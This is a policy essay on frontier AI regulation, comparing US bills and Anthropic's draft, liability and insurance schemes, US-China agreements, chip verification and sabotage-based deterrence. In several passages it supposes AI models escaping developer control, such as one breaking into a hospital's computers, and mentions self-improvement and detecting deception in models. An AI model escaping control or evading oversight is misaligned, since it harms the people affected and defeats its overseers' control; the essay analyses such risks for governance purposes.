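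Amodei's own proposals are stricter than his company's draft. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aeroplanes and proposed mandatory outside testing, with government power to block a model that failed. On 30 November, he set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The table combines the two essays.

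| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses models | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | Evaluators that register with Commerce but need no licence | A government agency or authorised private testers, plus embedded evaluators |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at Commerce's request | The government |
| What they must show | Imminent catastrophic risk, with a preliminary judgement enough at first | Foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophic harm | Unacceptable risk, in light of an outside assessment |
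| State laws on frontier safety | Federal law overrides them | Federal law overrides them, and states could not suspend a model for catastrophic risk | States can go further in most areas |

The choice between the first two columns depends on whether it seems worse to act too late or to delay a developer by mistake. If a model is about to help someone release a pathogen, weeks of argument in court could be disastrous. But a mistaken provisional order could delay a developer by 45 days, about as long as the delay Amodei called "very substantial" for a company only months ahead of its rivals. A government that disliked one company could use such orders to give its lead to a rival. Hashim thinks the draft reflects a fear of such misuse, because the administration had already targeted Anthropic.

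One compromise would let the Commerce Department stop a model immediately but require it to convince a judge within, say, ten days. That would protect the public during the most dangerous period and limit a mistaken order to ten days instead of 45.

The draft's rules on evaluators are harder to defend, because a developer could choose and pay any registered evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The pollution auditors in Gujarat behaved in much this way. The FRONTIER Act would exclude unqualified verifiers, but developers would still choose among the licensed ones. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

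After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He also said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that by circulating a weak bill, a company signals that it would accept one.

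The Senate has made less progress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Those talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

That same day, also the day of the White House accord, Democratic Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a separate bill that would have made safety review of frontier models mandatory. Federal agencies had been reviewing new models only with companies' consent, under an order Trump signed in June. Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects, and Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The failure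 is weak evidence of how many senators support mandatory review. If each of 100 senators independently had a 99 per cent chance of staying silent, a bill would pass this way only 37 per cent of the time.

### One national rule or a federal minimum

OpenAI supports a national standard but thinks states can build it first. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) calls this "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress later turns into a federal one. He wants states to agree only on published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He argues that additional rules that differ from state to state would confuse consumers and divert money from safety, especially at small companies. He also thinks the federal government should test for national security risks, because it has classified information and specialists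 that no state can match. A single American standard would also be easier to take into negotiations with other countries.

The case against separate testing by each state is persuasive, because fifty states could not each recruit people able to judge whether a model can design a pathogen, and a developer should not have to give its most dangerous findings to fifty offices. The case against different disclosure rules is weaker, because one document can often satisfy several states. A developer that can report an incident to Illinois within 72 hours can send California the same report well within its 15-day deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws are already a national standard in practice, since developers sell the same models everywhere.

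When developers follow one procedure nationwide, the strictest state can raise the standard for all of them. Lehane praises Illinois for adding audits, but Illinois could add them only because it did not simply copy California. If states had followed his advice to match each other in 2025, the common standard would have had no audits and a 15-day deadline. But New York's original bill was stronger than the law it passed, so pressure to converge can also weaken a law.

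Supporters of a federal minimum want Congress to set a standard that states may exceed. Amodei argued for this in his November essay, about six weeks after Politico published a draft from his company, Anthropic, that proposed the opposite for frontier safety. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override state law only on the specific matters it already covers. The strongest reason for a minimum is that Congress may take years to amend a law, while AI capabilities change in months. Anthropic's draft would have made this problem worse, since it never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that anyone who overrides state laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". The FRONTIER Act does more to meet this objection, because it would require a Commerce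 official to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year.

The FRONTIER Act also lets state attorneys general sue developers that break the federal rules, so states could enforce the federal standard even though they could not set a stricter one. This would help if a future administration lost interest in AI safety. However, a federal lawsuit takes priority over a state lawsuit about the same violation, so an administration could perhaps protect a favoured company by suing first and settling for a small penalty.

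Members of both parties oppose overriding state law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). That proposal included no federal safety rules in exchange. The newer bills include such rules, but Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, still called overriding state law a "non-starter" when Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier draft in June, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

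### Paying after the harm

Regulation sets out in advance what a developer must do, while liability leaves that decision to the developer and makes it pay if someone gets hurt. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm its product caused however careful it was.

Negligence and strict liability can lead a developer to take the same precautions but make different decisions about whether to release a product. Suppose an AI product would earn its developer $1.2 million and has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $100 million accident. A $500,000 test would halve that chance, and no further precaution is worth its cost. The developer runs the test under either rule, because it reduces the damages the developer expects to pay by at least $1 million. Under negligence, the developer then owes nothing if an accident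 happens, so it expects to keep $700,000 and releases the product. Under strict liability, it still faces a 1 per cent chance of paying $100 million, so it expects to lose $300,000 and does not release the product.

Strict liability puts more pressure than negligence on a company racing its rivals, because the company must pay for harm it causes even when it has taken reasonable care. It can also keep a useful product off the market if customers benefit by much more than they pay. Negligence avoids that problem but requires a court to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that few judges understand. Published frameworks and audits help, because a victim's lawyer can ask why one developer skipped a test that its rivals ran.

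Amodei prefers liability based on fault. He opposes weakening existing law and writes that complying with AI regulation should not by itself protect a company from liability. By contrast, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had published a safety protocol and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that had published a protocol but was careless would pay nothing, even if a $500,000 test would have prevented a disaster.

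The FRONTIER Act would similarly protect its verifiers. A victim of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct, and only over death or serious injury. Some protection makes sense, because few organisations would become verifiers if one missed fault could bankrupt them. The bill partly replaces liability with the threat of losing the licence. The Department of Commerce must revoke the licence if a model the verifier assessed turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair. This exception would give verifiers good reason to document the problems they find.

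### A $100 million accident with three causes

Suppose a chemical plant uses an AI assistant to control its valves. The assistant runs on a frontier developer's model that sometimes misreads sensor data. The vendor that built the assistant removed a check that would have caught the error, and the plant's night staff ignored an alarm. A leak causes $100 million of damage to the neighbours. A court finds the developer 50 per cent at fault, the vendor 30 per cent and the plant 20 per cent.

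The year before, this accident had a 2 per cent chance of happening, and any one of the three could have prevented it. If they all expect the court to divide the damages this way, each will spend at most 2 per cent of its own share on prevention.

| Party | Share of damages | Most it would pay for prevention | What its own precaution costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $50 million | $1 million | $1.2 million |
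| Vendor | $30 million | $600,000 | $700,000 |
| Plant | $20 million | $400,000 | $500,000 |

None of the three parties takes precautions, because each precaution would cost the party paying for it slightly more than it would save that party. Yet the expected damage is $2 million, and the plant could have prevented it for $500,000. Each party ignores the share of the damages that the others would pay, so dividing responsibility has created an externality among them.

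If the plant alone had to pay the $100 million, it would hire better night staff. But a court cannot always tell which party could have prevented an accident most cheaply. The parties can also solve the problem by contract. Better staffing would cost the plant only $100,000 more than the plant would gain from it, and the developer would gain $1 million, so the developer could offer a discount to customers that staff their alarms properly. The developer would need a way to check that they do.

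The sharing rule matters even more if one party cannot pay. Suppose the vendor owns only $10 million. In some states each party owes only its own share, so the neighbours would lose the other $20 million. In others they could collect the missing money from the developer, which would then pay $70 million. The developer's expected cost would rise to $1.4 million, so it would spend $1.2 million on fixing the model. The fix would protect the neighbours, but at more than twice what the plant would have spent. Making developers cover the shortfall also gives them a reason to refuse vendors too small to pay for their mistakes.

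### Harms larger than a company can pay for

Liability gives a frontier developer too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cause more harm than the company could pay for. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 billion, because it can lose no more than it is worth. It would therefore refuse to spend $10 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution is worth five times its cost. Switching from negligence to strict liability does not help, because the company still cannot pay more than it has, and after the worst disasters there might be no court to order payment.

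Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for risk before an accident. An insurer would charge a careless developer more and could require tests as a condition of cover. But insurers base prices on past losses, and AI has no record of catastrophes. One flawed model could also harm thousands of customers at once, which makes AI harder to insure than house fires.

The American nuclear industry has a partial solution. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each operator can lose money through another's carelessness, so each has a reason to want strict inspections everywhere. If five AI developers each promised $50 billion to a similar fund, the fund would cover only a twentieth of the $5 trillion disaster. But unlike ordinary liability,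 it would give each developer a financial reason to care whether the others were careful.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose a model escapes from its developer's control and does $5 million of damage, and experts judge that one such escape in 10,000 would have become a $5 trillion disaster. Averaged over all such escapes, the disaster damage is $500 million each. A court could add that amount to the $5 million, so the company would pay for the risk while it still had the money. This would give most companies a far stronger reason for caution than a $3 million fine.

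The outcome of the case would depend, however, on the order of magnitude of a probability like "one in 10,000", which nobody can estimate well. Heavy penalties for near misses would also give companies a reason to hide them. American aviation regulators address this problem by usually waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI law could similarly impose much smaller fines for escapes that developers report within 72 hours than for those that a regulator discovers later. The state laws would first have to count harmless escapes as incidents.

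### Whether the rules favour large companies

Much of the cost of following a safety law is the same for a large company as for a small one. If lawyers, reports and audits cost $5 million a year, that is 10 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 million, and less than 0.01 per cent for Anthropic at its recent revenue rate. A strict rule for all companies could therefore eliminate small competitors without making the leading ones any more careful. Critics also suspect large companies of shaping the rules. Route Fifty reports that California weakened SB 53 at the request of wealthy AI developers.

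The usual reply is that these laws exempt small companies from the expensive duties. For a company at the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold, the same $5 million is 1 per cent of revenue. The FRONTIER Act's most expensive requirement, a permanent outside verifier, applies only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development. If anything, thresholds like these help newcomers, who can compete for years before they face the same costs as the leaders.

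Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company that spends $3 billion on training and sells nothing would be exempt from the main duties in all three state laws. It would also be exempt from the FRONTIER Act's framework and audit rules, which have a revenue threshold of $50 million. Such a company might be trying to build superintelligence directly, with no customers to lose if it is careless. A bill that the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) published in July avoids this problem by defining frontier models by how well they perform dangerous tasks. That definition is more accurate, but a developer may not know whether it applies until it has trained and tested the model.

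Thresholds based on computing power have a related weakness. As training methods improve, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today may take a tenth of that in a few years. Its developer would then fall outside the law, even though the model was just as dangerous, unless regulators lowered the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, and it would bar states from filling the gap with their own audit or disclosure rules.

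## Agreements between the United States, China and other states

Even the strictest American law could not stop a Chinese developer from releasing a dangerous model. Only China's government could do that, and it may fear that caution would let the United States take the lead, just as American officials fear that caution would let China take it. States therefore face the same coordination problem as companies, but some of the remedies for companies do not work between states.

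No court can make a great power keep a treaty in the way that courts can enforce a company's contracts. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and the United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council. When Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, in 2023, the United States could do little except withhold its own data in return. The treaty also let either side withdraw on three months' notice, and three months could be a large part of a country's lead in AI.

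States also have more to lose than companies. A company that falls behind loses sales, but a government may fear that its rival will break into its command systems or find its submarines. States have more to hide as well. A company can let METR read its records, but an army that admits a rival's inspectors shows them what to attack. A military laboratory may also never release its models, so outsiders could not test them.

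### How a lead limits a slowdown

Amodei argues that democracies cannot safely slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian states. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and halves its speed, while China continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 18 months. By then, American AI is nine months behind where it would have been. At three quarters of full speed, the lead would last 36 months, but the total delay, and so the time gained for safety work, would still be nine months.

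This calculation assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's. But Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate that Chinese labs stay close partly through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one (Chhabra, 2025). If so, a slower United States would give them less to imitate. The table assumes that 40 per cent of China's progress comes from copying American models and that the United States runs at half speed.

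| China's response | China's speed | How long the lead lasts | Total American delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces any copying it loses with its own research | 100% | 18 months | 9 months |
| Keeps copying, but has less to copy | 80% | 30 months | 15 months |
| Can no longer copy at all | 60% | 90 months | 45 months |

Preventing copying could therefore provide far more time than the original lead. But the figures are only illustrative. Recursive self-improvement could make them much too optimistic, because a follower that automated its research might make months of ordinary progress in weeks.

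A larger lead would also allow a longer delay. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours extending the American lead for this reason, and because it would strengthen the American position in negotiations. But a rival may react as the gap widens. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would respond to an overwhelming American advantage, and how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination. If a small advantage would not do so, losing the lead for a few months matters less than Amodei thinks.

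The limit also loosens if China does not want to overtake the United States. A model that escapes its developer's control could harm China wherever it was built, so a Chinese government that took this danger seriously might slow down too. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that making China "properly scared" is one of the things missing from the safety debate.

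### What China's government says

Chinese officials have for years called for human control of AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in October 2023, asks states to keep AI under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, an obvious reference to American chip restrictions.

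Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said on 23 October 2026 that China and the United States have the ability and the responsibility to govern AI together and should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A month earlier, a government spokesperson had said that China was willing to continue talks through an official dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

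These statements are easy to make, and they don't show whether China would accept a slower pace. China does have some experience restraining its own companies. Since August 2023 it has required a security assessment for public chatbots that could influence opinion, although the assessments mostly concern political content.

Chinese researchers are also suspicious of the American companies asking for coordination. An article from a Fudan University centre on AI governance examined the commercial interests and political considerations behind Anthropic's proposals, though another from the centre called the long-term prospects for cooperation between the two countries promising. Amodei's language may make cooperation harder. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argued that China is unlikely to negotiate with people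 who call it a "grave danger".

### The September visit and the incident hotline

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents, and had kept chip controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had also held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

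Both governments then published the result in almost the same words. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. It says the two countries would set up an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, their armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), describes the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology "super intelligence".

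If a model escaped from an American test environment and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China might mistake this for an attack by the American government. American officials could use a channel between the two governments to explain what had happened and send technical details to help the hospital remove the model. But a government that really had attacked would give the same explanation, so China would need evidence, such as the developer's records of the escape.

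The governments have left much of this unsettled. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A channel is also useless if one side does not answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency.

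Commentators compared the channel to the nuclear hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Each side knew at the time which weapons it feared and who controlled them. But in an AI incident, neither government may know at first whose model is responsible, or even that a model is involved.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and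 President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the new agreement is vague, since an officer who approved 500 targets in an eight-hour shift would be involved in every decision while having less than a minute for each.

Neither the September list nor Bessent's November announcement limits how fast AI may advance. The Center for American Progress had urged the two governments to start discussing such limits in September, without expecting a treaty. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant at the time to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

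### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The rules have changed often. In December 2025, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, but his administration tightened restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The dispute remained unresolved after the meeting, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

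Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have world-class researchers but are held back by a shortage of computing power, and that loopholes in US export controls have helped them stay close to American labs. If this is right, tighter controls would lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a slowdown. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief behind the controls, that whoever first reaches artificial general intelligence wins everything.

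Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China and keep its export controls on chips. These aims conflict to some extent. The controls give China a reason to make its own chips, which foreigners would find harder to count than chips bought abroad. And if the United States will keep the controls whatever China does, they give China no reason to sign an agreement. The United States could instead offer to sell more chips in return for inspections of the data centres that use them. That would shorten the American lead, but the United States would need the lead less if the inspections worked.

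### Britain's Manchester Compact

Other governments have less influence over the pace of AI than the United States and China, but they can bring both countries into a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

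The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States and China both belong to it. However, it works by consensus and cannot enforce its declarations, so either country could weaken the text or sign it and do nothing. The disclosure proposal seems the most useful, because if an escaped model can attack computers in any country, the other 17 member countries have as much reason to want a warning as the two with a hotline. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain would be asking others for commitments it had not yet put into its own law.

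The Toda Peace Institute proposes a body with the authority to certify the most dangerous AI systems and, where necessary, restrict them. It wants the United Nations to take part and the body to have broader legitimacy than a coalition of democracies would. Such a body would be fairer to countries that bear the risks without building the models, but the United States and China, the two states it would most need to restrain, could refuse to obey it.

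### A ladder of possible agreements

Amodei's September essay describes a series of increasingly ambitious agreements that the United States might seek with China, starting with bans on plainly dangerous uses, then testing before release, and finally a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. The more ambitious agreements would do more to slow a race, but they are harder to verify, and a country would gain more by cheating on them.

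| Agreement | What each side must check | Possible means | What a cheat gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | That neither governments nor customers use AI this way | Tests of released models; spies and defectors for secret programmes | Often little, since the weapon could harm the cheat's own people |
| Testing before release | That developers test the same models they release | Comparing models' digital fingerprints; repeating the tests | A few weeks on each model |
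| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Which models do AI research, and with how much computing power | Monitoring chips, inspecting data centres, interviewing staff | A lead that grows until someone notices |

A ban needs less enforcement if breaking it brings little advantage, but states may still believe they would gain from breaking it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The United States and China could at least test each other's public AI models for dangerous answers. Many leading Chinese models are easy to examine because their developers publish the weights, although anyone who downloads the weights can also train the models to stop refusing dangerous requests.

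A developer that tests a model before release could publish a hash of it, which is a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. Anyone could then check published weights against the hash, but if the developer keeps the weights secret, an inspector would have to see them or trust a device that checks them. A state could also avoid a requirement to test before release by using a powerful model internally and never releasing it. A detailed test of a model's skill with biological weapons could itself teach someone how to make one, so the United States and China would probably share methods and keep some of the questions secret.

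A speed limit is much more tempting to break. If one country secretly doubles the speed of its research while the other keeps to the agreed pace, it gains a month for every month the breach goes undetected. If inspections are annual, it could gain a full year, more than the nine-month lead in the earlier example. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, pacing can collapse if rivals take a long time to detect a breach.

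### Checking chips and data centres

Inspectors can look for the chips used in a frontier training run, though they cannot search a country for a computer program. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model, proposes using the chips to check what developers train. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the model's training data and settings. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and rerun small parts of the training to see whether the recorded data and settings produced the same fingerprints.

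The sample of chips that inspectors check can be small. For example, if a country uses 20,000 of its million chips for a forbidden training run, inspectors who check 150 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20,000.

Sampling fails if the forbidden run uses chips that the inspectors do not know about. With cooling, 20,000 chips might use 28 megawatts, about as much as 23,000 American homes. Many ordinary data centres use at least that much, so a satellite could see the building without revealing its purpose. Counting chips where they are made is easier, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, but the count would miss chips made in China, smuggled chips and those sold before it began. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers ten methods together. Some of them,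 such as satellite images and energy monitoring, need little cooperation from the suspected country.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are cautiously optimistic that states could eventually rely on six largely independent approaches to verification: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that depend on people, such as protecting whistleblowers. If the approaches were fully independent and each had only an even chance of catching a violation, together they would miss fewer than two violations in a hundred. But some of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends speeding up that work now, which seems right whatever one thinks of a treaty, because governments need a way to check compliance before they can choose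 an agreement.

A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to verify than a limit on recursive self-improvement. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, which a monitoring device can detect. AI agents that design experiments use chips in much the same way as a chatbot that answers customers, so an inspector would need to know what the agents were working on. That would come close to reading a company's or an army's research secrets.

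The Toda Peace Institute wants negotiators to draw on experience with arms control, which has produced working inspections between enemies. New START, for example, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Inspectors could count warheads, and hiding ten beyond the treaty's limit of 1,550 would hardly have changed the balance of power. But a single hidden AI model could be a country's whole advantage, and an engineer can copy it onto a few disks. AI chips also have far more civilian uses than weapons-grade uranium, and private companies own most of the chips.

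### Deterrence by sabotage

States that cannot agree might still restrain each other by threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe one such arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sees a rival making a bid for sole control of superintelligence would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in training and going as far as attacks on data centres. Each state knows this, so none expects such a bid to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, and suggest making it more stable by spelling out how a conflict would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

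States could deter one another from pursuing dangerous AI projects by threatening to attack those projects. This requires neither trust nor a treaty, and the threat provides a penalty that no court can impose. In the prisoner's dilemma, that penalty could make restraint the better choice. But a state must notice a dangerous project in time, and recursive self-improvement may give no clear signal. If five of every hundred suspicious projects are real bids for dominance, and spies flag 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, they would flag 14 projects on average, more than nine of them harmless. If a state attacked every flagged project, most of its attacks on nuclear-armed rivals would be mistakes.

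A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI projects would have to strike before the rival has harmed anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. The threat of sabotage may therefore seem less credible, and carrying it out could start a war. Sabotage may also achieve little if the rival keeps copies of its models elsewhere. Fear of sabotage gives states a reason to bury data centres and spread out their chips, which would make inspections harder.

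Deterrence and agreements could still support each other. Inspections could show that a suspicious project was harmless, and the possibility of sabotage would give each state a reason to allow them. This would work only if a state believed that opening its data centres to inspectors made an attack less likely, even though the inspectors would learn where to attack.

### What states must do and what companies can do without them

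Only governments can make promises for their armed forces, admit foreign inspectors to military sites, or control what crosses a border. Only they can spy on a rival's secret projects without breaking their own laws, or decide how to respond to a broken treaty. An evaluator embedded in a company can confirm that the company has paused a training run, but cannot tell China what the Pentagon is doing.

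States may also have to pay for harm that crosses borders, because a victim can rarely collect damages from a foreign company that has no property in the victim's country. Space law offers a precedent in a 1972 convention that makes a state liable for damage on the ground in another country from an object it launches, even if the state was careful. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars. A similar rule for AI models that escape would give governments a financial reason to supervise their developers, although tracing a model to its origin may be harder than identifying a satellite.

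Companies can cooperate on some safety work across borders without waiting for a treaty. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 17 Chinese companies made separate safety commitments that December. Developers in both countries can publish safety research and test methods, examine each other's public models, and warn one another about attacks that work on many models.

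Export controls limit cooperation between American and Chinese AI developers. The United States put the Chinese developer Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, so American companies generally need a licence to send it controlled technology. The rules largely exempt published research, which makes open publication the safest way for developers in the two countries to help each other. Publication works well for sharing methods of detecting deception in models, but a public warning about a new way to make a model dangerous would also reach attackers. The hotline between the two governments may be a better route for such warnings.
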